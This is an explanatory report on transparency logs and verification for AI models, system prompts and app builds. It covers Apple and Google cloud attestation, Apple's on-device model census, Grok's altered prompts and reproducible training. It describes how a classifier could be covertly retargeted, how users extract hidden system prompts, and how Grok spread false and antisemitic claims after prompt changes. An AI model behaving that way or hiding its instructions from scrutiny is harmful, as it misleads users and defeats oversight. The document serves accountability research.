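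Even in the best case, where the model is inside the package, the log entry would not stand out, because new SafetyCore versions appear every week or two, each with new hashes. The release note that APKMirror shows for a May 2026 version says only that SafetyCore "is launching to support on-device safety features", although it had launched about a year and a half earlier.

The entry would help a researcher who had kept the earlier model. A model's file specifies its number of outputs, so comparing the two files would show that four had become five. To find out what the new output responded to, the researcher would then have to run thousands of varied pictures through the model and look at those with high scores. If the log had witnesses, the entry would also show that this was the file Google had published to everyone, so Google could hardly dismiss it as a forgery.

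A careful attacker would retrain one of the four existing outputs to respond to the symbol instead of adding a new one. The file would keep the same structure and have slightly different weights, as it would after an ordinary improvement. The phone would then blur the symbol as though it were nudity.

Google could make this kind of change riskier by logging the model file with a plain description of each output and its threshold. If a phone then blurred even one photograph of a flag, that could show Google had signed a false statement.

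## Apple's logged cloud servers and the unlogged models on its phones

An Android phone will install a Google app that is missing from Google's log. An iPhone enforces logging, but only for Apple's servers. When an AI request is too large for the phone's own models, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a service Apple announced in 2024, and encrypts it so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. The iPhone does not check its own models this way, although Apple can replace some of them between system updates.

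### One request, step by step

A server has to read a request in order to answer it, so Apple could not use end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages secret from the company that carries them. Apple promised instead that its servers would use each request only to answer it and then delete it, and that outsiders could inspect the software responsible. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design announcement, a request goes through these stages:

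1. The phone assembles the request, which consists of the prompt, the name of the model it needs and some settings.
2. The phone asks for servers. Its message passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The message carries a single-use credential that proves the request is legitimate without identifying the owner.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, replies with a group of servers that are likely to be free.
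4. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attestation, which contains hashes of the software the server is running. If no release in Apple's public log has the same hashes, the phone rejects the server.
5. The phone encrypts the request, and then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

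Step 4 resembles a browser refusing a certificate without log timestamps. The phone checks every request, and the owner needs no cable or computer. Apple already had experience with this kind of enforcement because it sets the rules for the certificate logs that its devices accept.

Apple also makes it harder to target a particular person's requests. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so it can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server, and only a few servers can decrypt any one request. Apple wants to ensure that nobody can target one user without attacking the whole system, which would be easier to notice.

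### What the phone takes on trust

The phone enforces the log immediately, but Apple may publish the software behind an entry later. It promised to do so within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant software update came out first. A bad release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine its code, though the log entry would still be evidence of what the servers had been running.

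The published software also leaves out much of what determines what a model looks for. Apple's list includes the operating system, the applications and the relevant executable files, but not the models' weights. If Apple retrained a cloud model and logged the result, outsiders would see a new hash but have no weights to test. The prompt comes from the phone, so Apple could change any instructions its software adds there without a new server release.

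Some settings can change while a server is running. On 7 July, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a much-expanded contents page for Apple's security guide to the service. The new version, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, has a chapter on properties that Apple can configure at runtime and files it distributes to the servers from the cloud. A log of software images would reveal changes to these properties and files only if Apple logged them too. The guide also covers a system that writes descriptions of recordings from home security cameras, and what that system picks out depends on its model and instructions.

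Attestation also depends on Apple. The phone accepts a server's report because its signature traces back to a certificate that Apple controls. The security firm Trail of Bits objected soon after the announcement that this limits the guarantee to users, since Apple effectively owns the attestation keys (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)). If Apple certified a machine that misreported its software, the machine could report the hashes of a harmless logged release, and the phone would send it the request.

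Apple's main safeguard here is supervising the people who install the servers. Several of its teams cross-check each machine, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. In a report that Apple (2026) published, Ernst & Young examined the company's account of its controls over this work from May 2025 to April 2026. These are useful checks on a dishonest employee or supplier, but audits missed the failings at Symantec's Korean partner, and the phone cannot verify an audit.

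In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two changes that partly address Trail of Bits' concerns. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so Apple alone could not forge a convincing report for those parts. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and it still decides which software its phones will accept.

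The design announcement does not mention independent witnesses for the log, so it does not rule out a split view. The anonymous routing would make a split view harder to exploit, because Apple would also have to get the targeted phone's request to a server running the release that appeared only in that phone's log.

Outsiders examine the system. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that a researcher had earned a $150,000 bounty for finding a flaw in Apple's servers.

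### Google's version, and a review of its log

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes the hash of each server application in a ledger before the application handles any traffic. Google's internal systems check a server's attestation before giving it access to a secret key, and the phone communicates only with servers that can prove they control that key. The phone doesn't use the ledger to decide which servers to trust, so it could accept an unlogged server if Google's systems approved it.

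Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 100 days of work by ten consultants. They concluded that the service gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data. For instance, Google could make its central authorisation system approve a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. They regard this as unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a way to extract data from it. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but modern AI takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle.

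The log was one of several components in a 44-day stage of the review, and the consultants did not examine its cryptography exhaustively. They still found several weaknesses in the procedure for checking it:

- Only Google, and auditors to whom it gave access to its internal systems, could check whether the servers had been compromised.
- The instructions did not explain how to tell whether the keys that endorsed a piece of software were the right ones, so a check could succeed with an attacker's keys.
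- Google's demonstration skipped the test of whether an endorsement was in the public log, apparently leaving auditors to do that by hand.
- A checking tool repeated whatever text it received, so a malicious input could make a fake result look valid on screen. Google said it had fixed this.
- Some programs might depend on separate configuration files with security settings that the log did not track.

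The last of these matters most for a model's targets, since a threshold or a list of categories could be stored in such a file. Anderson and colleagues recommended logging those files too. They did not review the phone apps that use the service or the AMD-based platform that isolates some of its servers. Google promised in its brief to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

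In September 2026 Google announced a further addition to Private AI Compute, a server-side memory, in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). The memory would follow users from one device to another, as Pogorelec reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). The 2025 brief had described a system that discarded a user's data at the end of each session. A log matters more when data is stored, because a later version of the software might search what an earlier version had saved.

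### A census of the models on the phone

iPhones also run hundreds of models locally, and researchers had paid them much less attention than Apple's cloud service. In November 2026 Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), published what they believe is the first systematic study of the models built into Apple's operating systems. They collected 1,137 model files and bundles from eight sources: six sets of system software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, an old iPhone X, and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The total includes many copies of the same model on different platforms.

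The virtual iPhone alone had 320 model files in 54 groups. Of those files, 32 were for voice services, 27 ranked search results, 22 managed power, 17 analysed sounds and 6 filtered text messages.

Apple ships most models in a compiled form and provides no public tool for reversing the compilation. Agyemang and colleagues wrote a converter and tried it on 855 compiled bundles. It turned 155 into files that standard software can load and run. Another 566 did not contain the kind of program the converter handles but ran in Apple's own software, and the remaining 134 failed. Across the whole collection, at least 368 items had unencrypted weights, which anyone with the file could read.

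An outsider can therefore inspect a good deal, though not always enough to tell what a model looks for. The message filter for American English first separates promotional messages from transactional ones, such as delivery notices, then sorts the transactional ones into orders, reminders, finance and others. Its network takes a table of numbers instead of text, and Agyemang and colleagues could not find the component that turns a message into that table. They ran the network with a substitute, so their results may differ from what a real phone does with the same message.

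The filter counts a message as promotional only if it scores at least 0.85, a threshold stored in a separate file. Apple could therefore reclassify messages by editing that file alone. The file also has lists for text patterns, all empty on the test device. An update that filled them in could make the phone look for particular words without a new model.

### Three ways for a model to arrive

Models reach Apple's devices by three routes.

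| Route | When the model can change | Does every phone get the same file? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed system volume, the protected part of storage that holds the operating system | Only with the operating system | It should, for the same device and system version |
| A/B test assets, which let Apple try out variants | Between system updates | No, because the variants differ on purpose |
| On-demand downloads | Between system updates | Only if they need the same assets |

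The sealed volume is the easiest to check. Apple signs it, and the phone verifies the seal when it starts up. Apple also distributes the system images publicly, so a researcher can download one, extract a model and compare it with somebody else's copy. Agyemang and colleagues compared models across platforms this way and found that all 22 model files of one type on the iPad were identical to the iPhone versions. Apple can also change system software through Background Security Improvements, described in its platform security guide (Apple, 2026), but the census does not list this channel as a route for models.

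A system image does not show which test variants or downloads a phone will receive later. Agyemang and colleagues say the virtual iPhone was their only source with both kinds of asset, and they had to remove Apple's restrictions from it to copy the assets. Their census therefore records what Apple sent to one virtual device, and would not include a file that Apple sent only to a few hundred phones.

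Downloads can also affect models already on the phone. In the first test session, the filter for Brazilian Portuguese would not load because it needed a language component that the phone had not downloaded. The filter worked in a later session, after the component had been downloaded. A hash of the filter would be the same in both sessions, even though the phone could use the filter only in the later one.

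Even if researchers copied the models from many phones, a targeted file would be hard to recognise, because files differ for ordinary reasons and an unfamiliar hash would be weak evidence of targeting. The American and Indian versions of the message filter have different designs, and phones in the same country get different files when Apple tests variants. Phones can also retrain three kinds of model on their owner's behaviour, so the weights of those models could legitimately differ from one owner to the next.

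Agyemang and colleagues studied what a hostile app, a person with control of the phone, or a stranger sending it messages could do. They therefore assumed that Apple's system images and signed assets were authentic, and they excluded malicious insiders at Apple. Those assumptions are sensible for their question, but they rule out the covert change that a log would be meant to expose. The study can show what a model on one device contained, but not whether Apple gave another owner something different.

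### Would a log help?

Apple has used transparency logs for its cloud servers and for the keys that identify people in iMessage, and it sets rules for the logs that record website certificates. As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign of an Apple log for the models on its phones or for the assets those phones download. Apple would at least have published a root hash for the list used by its abandoned photo-matching system of 2021.

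Apple already has most of the parts it would need to stop its phones from loading unlogged models. Agyemang and colleagues recommend adding a missing part, a hash check on every model file as it loads, because they found no check of individual files after the phone had verified the system volume at start-up. They expect the hash check to add little overhead.

Deciding what to put in a log entry would be harder. In three cases, the Apple TV copy of a model had the same weights as the other copies and differed only in an internal build label. A hash of the whole bundle would differ between these copies even though the model was the same, while a hash of the weights alone would stay the same if a threshold changed. The log would therefore need separate entries for the weights, the settings and any components that the model downloads. Each test variant would need its own entry, stating which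 phones were meant to receive it. For models that retrain themselves, the log could cover only the version Apple supplied.

A log of this kind would also help users verify the cloud service. SecurityWeek reported that Apple had published the source code of Thimble, the part of the system that enforces the server log on the phone (*Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*). Researchers can read how the check should work, but iPhones run the copy inside iOS, which Apple does not appear to log either. If an iPhone received a version of iOS with the check removed, it would send its requests to any server Apple chose, and the server log would show nothing unusual.

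## Assistants' hidden instructions: Grok's altered prompt and Apple's prompt files

Developers can use plain English to tell a language model what to look for. They write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally doesn't see. The prompt may give the assistant a name and tone, list topics to refuse, or tell the assistant to watch for something in the user's messages and report it.

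A model's weights can fill gigabytes and take weeks or months to train, but a system prompt is usually a few pages long and the developer can replace it in seconds. Adding "If a photo shows a protest, put the word 'event' in its description" would change what a phone's photo assistant looks for without changing any hash of the weights.

Prompts should be the easiest kind of target to log, because anyone who reads English can roughly understand an entry. In 2025, after someone altered a prompt for the chatbot Grok, its maker xAI (now called SpaceXAI) began publishing its prompts, but without a transparency log.

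### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies to posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone changed the bot's prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the change made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

Users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. *Make The Prompt Public*, an article by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the added instruction as Grok recited it, which was to treat the genocide narrative as real "even if the query is unrelated". The article warns that Grok may have made the text up, and that some people suspected a connected tool instead of the prompt. If the text is genuine, that phrase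 is what made the change noticeable. An instruction limited to questions about South Africa would have slanted only answers that people expected to be about South Africa, and few of them would have had another answer to compare.

xAI said that whoever made the change had got round its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the promised remedies: stricter checks on prompt changes, a team watching Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and their edit histories. The public would be able to comment on every change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

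### The July text that was not on GitHub

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its public prompts telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). Anyone reading the prompts on GitHub could see a likely cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects and compares system prompts, guessed that the cause was this line and another that told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased.

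xAI then gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of retired instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

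The line in the published prompt was real and may have contributed, but xAI blamed retired instructions that the public could not read. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the updates. Automatic updates might still have missed the retired instructions, which came in through other code rather than an edit to the current prompt. Readers of the repository had no way to check whether the published prompt matched what xAI's servers were running.

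Reading the right text would not have been enough to predict Grok's behavior either. Both suspect lines read like advice about tone. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone could explain the episode, since a similar change would not push other companies' models into Nazism. A prompt's effect depends on the model's weights, so a monitor can see what the developer asked for but can't be sure what the model will do.

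Publishing the prompts worked better a week later, when xAI changed them to correct two behaviours in the newly released Grok 4. The model had been searching the web for its own surname and finding a meme that called it "MechaHitler", and it had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI posted the changes, so Willison could link to the exact edits, including the words "even when asked", which xAI later added to one of them.

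SpaceXAI later stopped keeping its published prompts up to date. In September 2026 the company had updated other projects on GitHub that month, but its page listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. It had released newer models since the November update, and *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts that people have extracted from assistants, includes one for Grok 4.2. About 4,400 GitHub users had starred the prompt repository, so the updates did not stop for lack of interest.

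Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* still gives the company a point for its system prompt because the repository exists. This is one of only 14 points out of 100 that xAI earned in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). A developer can earn the point by disclosing the text and explaining where it applies for at least one product, without showing that the text is the one in use.

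### Getting a prompt out of the assistant

Outsiders can also ask an assistant to recite its prompt. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same text every time, which is decent evidence that the text was real. The results for Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, were less clear. It told one user that it could not show its prompt, which Willison first took for deliberate secrecy and then thought might be a display fault. Another user did extract a text, but Willison noted that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

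Willison's tests make it almost certain that GPT-5 has a hidden prompt. Developers who call the model from their own programs can supply a system prompt, and Willison supplied one containing only "speak french", then asked for the date. GPT-5 gave the correct date in French, so the model had received the date from another source. Another user had extracted a longer hidden text that set the model's "oververbosity" to 3, and when Willison asked GPT-5 about that setting, it answered "about 3/10". The tests can't show that the extracted text is complete.

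Some ways of steering a model leave no text to extract. A language model scores each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Software on the server can adjust the scores before the model picks a word. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend brand A or brand B. Adding 0.47 to A's score and subtracting 0.92 from B's changes the odds from 50–50 to 80–20. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that such adjustments can produce any set of probabilities exactly, as long as it doesn't require a word the model would never use. A different model could produce the same probabilities with no adjustment, so nobody can tell the two apart from their answers alone. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider adjusts scores covertly, but a log that contained only prompts would not record such adjustments.

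### The instruction files on a Mac

Instructions stored on the user's own device are easier to access. In August 2024, people testing a beta of macOS 15.1, Apple's Mac operating system, found the instructions for several of its AI features in ordinary text files. One told the model to act as a mail assistant and pick out the questions in an email. Another told it not to hallucinate, or invent facts. The instructions for the feature that turns an owner's photos into short films ruled out religious, political or sad stories, among others.

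The testers found the files in the folder where macOS keeps assets it downloads separately from the system, so Apple could have replaced the instructions without releasing a new version of macOS.

The testers who found the files could read the instructions themselves, which Google's app log would not have let them do. But they saw only what was on their own Macs that week, so they could not tell whether Apple had sent the same text to everyone, how it differed from earlier versions, or when it next changed. A readable log would have shown every version from the first, and witnesses would have ruled out a different version for one person.

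A determined owner can probably still read similar files in 2026, though less easily. In 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of filter files for Apple's on-device models, which listed words and phrases that features should reject or remove. The Mac had to decrypt the files to use them, and the developer recovered the key from a running program. Agyemang and colleagues found in their census of Apple's models that iPhones are more tightly locked. Probably no one would examine an instruction file sent to a single owner.

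### Who publishes prompts

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares eight developers. As of November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, apparently no longer counting xAI, which had neglected its repository.

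Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, along with changes to them. The policy doesn't cover the service that other developers build on. Willison found that the published text also left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use, which can specify when an assistant should search someone's files or send a message.

Willison does roughly what a monitor does for a log. Willison had Anthropic's coding assistant split the company's page into separate files with artificial dates, then wrote up the differences between two releases. In August 2026 Willison also highlighted a passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls, which had made Anthropic suspend two of its models that June. The passage instructs the model to confirm the facts and stay even-handed. Because Anthropic has a stake in this political dispute, it is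 useful that anyone can read these instructions, but outsiders still can't check whether its servers use the published text.

Practice also differs within companies. OpenAI's instructions for Codex, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, are public, and for GPT-5.5 they included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless relevant. Mistral, a French developer, publishes its own coding agent's prompts with the source code. When prompts are published this way, a log of program releases would cover them too, but not anything the company's server adds afterwards, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.

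The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public doesn't see it.

### What a log of instructions would need

A useful log would have a signed entry for every version of every instruction file, including short-lived versions. Each entry would give the text, the feature and model it applies to, the start date, and which countries or what share of users receive it. Witnesses would sign the log's checkpoints.

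The device would have to refuse any instruction file that arrived without an inclusion proof and keep using the previous file. For an assistant that runs on a company's servers, the user's device would need an attestation that covers the prompt as well as the software.

The July incident shows why an inclusion proof is not enough. xAI's retired instructions had presumably once been in use, so a complete log would have contained them, and a device that checked only whether the text was in the log would have accepted them again. Each entry therefore needs an expiry date, or the device must refuse any version older than the latest it has seen.

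Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, built a system that applies this kind of check to the requests a model sends to outside tools, not to prompts. Their software writes each request in a standard format, checks it against a set of rules, confirms that it is recent, signs it, verifies the signature, and records it in a Merkle tree. It blocks any request that fails a check. In tests with three language models and up to 50,000 requests, verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, too short a delay to notice when an instruction file loads. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, altered, repeated or forbidden requests, so about one in a hundred may still have got through. It was not designed to defend against insiders or a dishonest verification server, which are the main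 concerns when the company itself is under suspicion.

Most prompts also contain parts that the software assembles at the moment of use. The Grok 3 prompt that xAI published in May 2025 includes conditions that add or drop lines depending on whether search and memory are switched on. A log could handle the parts differently:

| Part of the prompt | In the public log | Only on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
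| Fixed instructions | The full text | Nothing |
| Lines that depend on a setting | Every possible line and its condition | The settings in force |
| Regional or experimental variants | The text of each variant and who should get it | Which variant arrived |
| The owner's data, such as messages | The rule for what the software inserts | The data |
| Text retrieved from the web | The rule for choosing it | The retrieved passage |

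Monitors need to check the variants most carefully. If a version were meant for 300 phones in one country, those phones would accept it as legitimate, but anyone reading the log would see it and could ask what it was for.

Retrieved text is harder to control. A company could log a harmless prompt telling the assistant to follow the guidance on a certain web page, and then edit the page. Even without bad intent, retrieved text can change what a model does, as the "MechaHitler" meme did when Grok 4 found it. Logging the rule for selecting text would expose the company's reliance on that page, but it would not help much with unintended effects like Grok's.

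Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VCT* that public logs don't suit conversations because of privacy, so they built a Python prototype that keeps a private record. The user and the server both sign a single hash that covers all the user's conversations, and the user's devices compare these hashes to catch a server that shows them different histories. The record added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. A phone could include a hash of each fully assembled prompt in such a record, so that an owner who later became suspicious could prove which text the model had received.

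Two other 2026 proposals cover more of the system but have not been implemented. Camargo suggests a signed statement with separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval setup, any score adjustments and the sampling settings, plus a log of changes. Auditors could then see which of these had changed between a test and normal use, but the public might see only hashes. Camargo adds that such a statement can't show whether a policy is fair.

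*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, since companies often switch requests between models and versions without telling the user. The receipt would name the model requested and the one that answered, note any tools or safety restrictions, and mark whatever the company had left out. Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms in April 2026 and found parts of such a record but no complete receipt, and has not yet measured how often routes change in practice. The proposed fields don't include the system prompt. Adding a hash of the prompt would let a user look up the matching log entry, though the company would still be writing its own receipt.

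### Secrecy and delayed publication

Some instructions become less effective when people can read them. A scammer who knew that a phone's call screener flagged requests for gift cards would ask for something else. AI Futures Project, which wants prompts to be public, accepts that a list of the most dangerous bomb-making techniques should be kept secret. It suggests that companies redact such passages, explain why, and have outside experts vouch for the redacted text.

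The commercial argument for secrecy also has some merit. OpenAI built study mode mostly out of written instructions, and a rival with the text could copy much of the feature. But rivals can already read prompts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in *System Prompts Leaks*, so keeping prompts secret mainly hides them from ordinary users, who are less likely to look for them.

Delaying publication would protect a detector while its instructions were new. On the day the instructions took effect, the company would use a random value to create a commitment to the text and log it. Perhaps 90 days later, it would publish the text and the random value so that anyone could check that the wording had not changed. If the company hashed each paragraph separately and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, it could withhold one dangerous paragraph and reveal the rest.

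With enforcement, this would have helped in July 2025 even before the wording was published. A log entry at 11 p.m. on 7 July would have shown that Grok's instructions had changed shortly before the antisemitic posts, and the company could not have substituted a different text later. The wording would have come out by 5 October, too late for anyone harmed in the meantime. A company might refuse to publish on the due date, but monitors could list every overdue entry, so the refusal would be public.

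AI Futures Project would rely on ordinary law to keep companies honest about their published prompts, because companies fear punishment for explicit lies and employees who know of a secret prompt can report it. This is reasonable protection against a deliberate fraud that involves many people, but it would have helped little in July, when, according to xAI, old code brought the instructions back and nobody intended to lie.

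Publishing instructions immediately seems to do little harm for most assistants, since Anthropic has done it for more than two years. Delaying publication makes more sense for tools that look for scams or abuse, and the right delay depends on how quickly their instructions go out of date. If a company rewrites its scam detector's instructions every two weeks, publishing a version it stopped using two months earlier helps criminals very little.

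## Rebuilding the app and the weights: Signal and OPEN-1B

Anyone can read a logged prompt, but a log entry for an app or a model is usually a hash, so a reader can't tell from it what went into the file. Readers can check this with a reproducible build if the developer publishes the source code. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has supported this check on Android since 2016. In September 2026 the company Gensyn extended the idea to a language model, OPEN-1B, by publishing what an outsider needs to repeat its training.

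### Compiling Signal

moxie0 (2016), in *Reproducible Signal builds for Android*, listed four commands and called the work "a weekend hack". The procedure has grown since then, partly because Google Play now delivers the app in several pieces. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The owner looks up which version of Signal is on the phone and downloads the source code for exactly that version.
2. A computer compiles the code inside a container, a packaged set of build tools. A different version of the compiler could produce a different file.
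3. The owner connects the phone by cable and copies off the installed pieces, typically one main file, one for the phone's processor and one for its screen.
4. A script unpacks each pair of files, compares the contents and prints either "APKs match!" or "APKs don't match!"

Some differences are unavoidable. The owner's copy lacks the official digital signature, so the script skips the signing files. Google Play also edits the app on its way to the phone. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025), a project that promotes this kind of checking, quoted Signal developer Greyson Parrelli on the store's recent practice of adding attributes to files that describe the app's languages and resources. The script could not ignore those files, so it had to examine each difference inside them, and Parrelli worried that this would complicate a script people could easily read.

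Signal's *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences* made that change. It added 1,736 lines across eight files, including documentation and settings, and removed a sentence describing the script as short and easy to examine. Losing that simplicity matters because someone could hide a change in any difference the script accepts. For years, the script had skipped a file that indexes the app's text and other resources.

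Signal runs the rebuild automatically every day. This catches accidental breakage, but Signal is checking itself, and the check doesn't examine the copy on anyone else's phone. It is unclear how many outsiders make the comparison. In the forum discussion *Reproducible build of Signal*, one contributor said the app had been reproducible for years in theory but not in practice.

Other projects do publish results. F-Droid, an alternative Android app store, lists its attempts to rebuild the apps it distributes. For one app, it listed seven successes between June and December 2025, after failures with two earlier versions. *Reproducible builds for Android apps*, a 2026 talk, reported that 62.4% of the apps in another repository had reproducible builds.

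One person's successful check may not help anyone else. Stegerman (2024) points out in *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?* that two friends with different phones receive different files, so they can't confirm each other's results. Google Play chooses which pieces of an app to send to each device, and Stegerman adds that it may send more later. A log with an entry for each piece would help, because one person could rebuild a piece for everyone who received one with the same hash. Google's app log doesn't yet cover other developers' apps.

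### Why iPhone owners can't do the same

Apple encrypts the apps in its store with FairPlay, its copy-protection system, even if they are free and their source code is public. An owner can't extract the readable program without jailbreaking the phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions. According to davek, the Google executive who defended Android's log, Apple makes reproducible builds "impossible" for apps.

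The messaging company Telegram has a partial version of this for its iPhone app. According to Telegram's *Reproducible Builds for iOS and Android*, the check requires a jailbroken phone, at least an hour and a half, and about 90 gigabytes of disk space for a virtual Mac. Even a successful comparison leaves out the Apple Watch app, some files that Apple's store recompiles, and five encrypted components, including those for notifications and sharing.

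Testing a jailbroken phone also wouldn't show whether someone else had been sent a special version of the app. That person would have to jailbreak their own phone to find out. Telegram says Apple could solve the encryption problem by allowing unencrypted apps, which it could still sign.

### A rebuild that copies the weights

In 2016, the rebuild of Signal did not cover the code for voice calls, which the build process copied into the app as precompiled libraries. The rebuilt app could match the distributed one even if nobody outside Signal had seen the libraries' source code.

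A classifier in an open-source app would be in the same position. Its weights would be one more file in the source folder, and the comparison would succeed whatever the classifier looked for. To check the weights, an outsider would have to repeat the training. For weights, the equivalent of source code is the training data, the training program, the random seeds (the starting values for random choices) and the order of training steps.

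Repeating the training usually gives slightly different weights, which have a completely different hash. The main reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each calculation. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a small difference carries forward.

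*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites research showing that if an auditor accepts weights that are merely close, a cheater can exploit that tolerance to forge a training record that passes the test.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. An auditor has a different machine, so Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that gives identical results on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe how they removed each source of difference:

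| Source of difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Chips add long sums in different orders | Use one order everywhere |
| Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, and others round twice | Always round twice |
| Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and Nvidia's normally don't | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Chips generate different random numbers from the same seed | Calculate each number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
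| The order of the training data depends on how many chips share the work | Fix the order first, then divide the data |
| Clusters of different sizes combine their chips' results differently | Fix the order of combination, so that one machine can imitate it |

### What Gensyn published

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days. The run took 80,957 steps and used 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a tool for auditing the run, a copy of the model's state every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. The data came from four public collections of web pages, educational pages, computer code, and science and mathematics.

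The reproducible software ran about five times slower than ordinary software on the full cluster, so Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. Gensyn also has a commercial reason to accept the slowdown. Its paper *Verde* describes a market in which anyone can sell computing time, whether from a data centre or a MacBook, and buyers need a way to check strangers' work.

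### Auditing one step

Since no volunteer could replay the whole run, Donaghy and colleagues want many people to certify one step each. For a typical step, the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor obtains the model's state from just before the step.
2. The audit tool works out which text the cluster used. A typical step used 288 batches of 16,384 tokens, six for each of the 48 chips.
3. The auditor's computer imitates the 48 chips one after another and combines their results in the cluster's order.
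4. The computer updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

Donaghy and colleagues don't say how long a replay takes, but their speed measurements allow an estimate. Eight H100s processed about 42,100 tokens a second, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. A laptop would probably need hours. The published states are 100 steps apart, so an auditor may first have to replay the steps between the last published state and the one being checked, which could take a day on one H100. Replaying the entire run on that chip would take about two and a half years.

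The OPEN-1B paper reports no outside audits and doesn't say what share of the training steps anyone has checked. It describes only comparisons that the developers made themselves. Training stopped and restarted several times, and they compared the hashes of the steps they had to repeat.

The share of steps checked matters because a cheater may need to alter very little. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. If auditors checked a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 1% chance of finding a single altered step, and about a 10% chance of finding at least one of ten. Volunteers who picked steps at random would need about 960,000 replays, on average, to cover all 80,957, so somebody would have to assign the steps to them.

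Anyone can check whether a reported mismatch is real by replaying the same step. A reported match is less useful to strangers, because a dishonest volunteer could post one without replaying anything.

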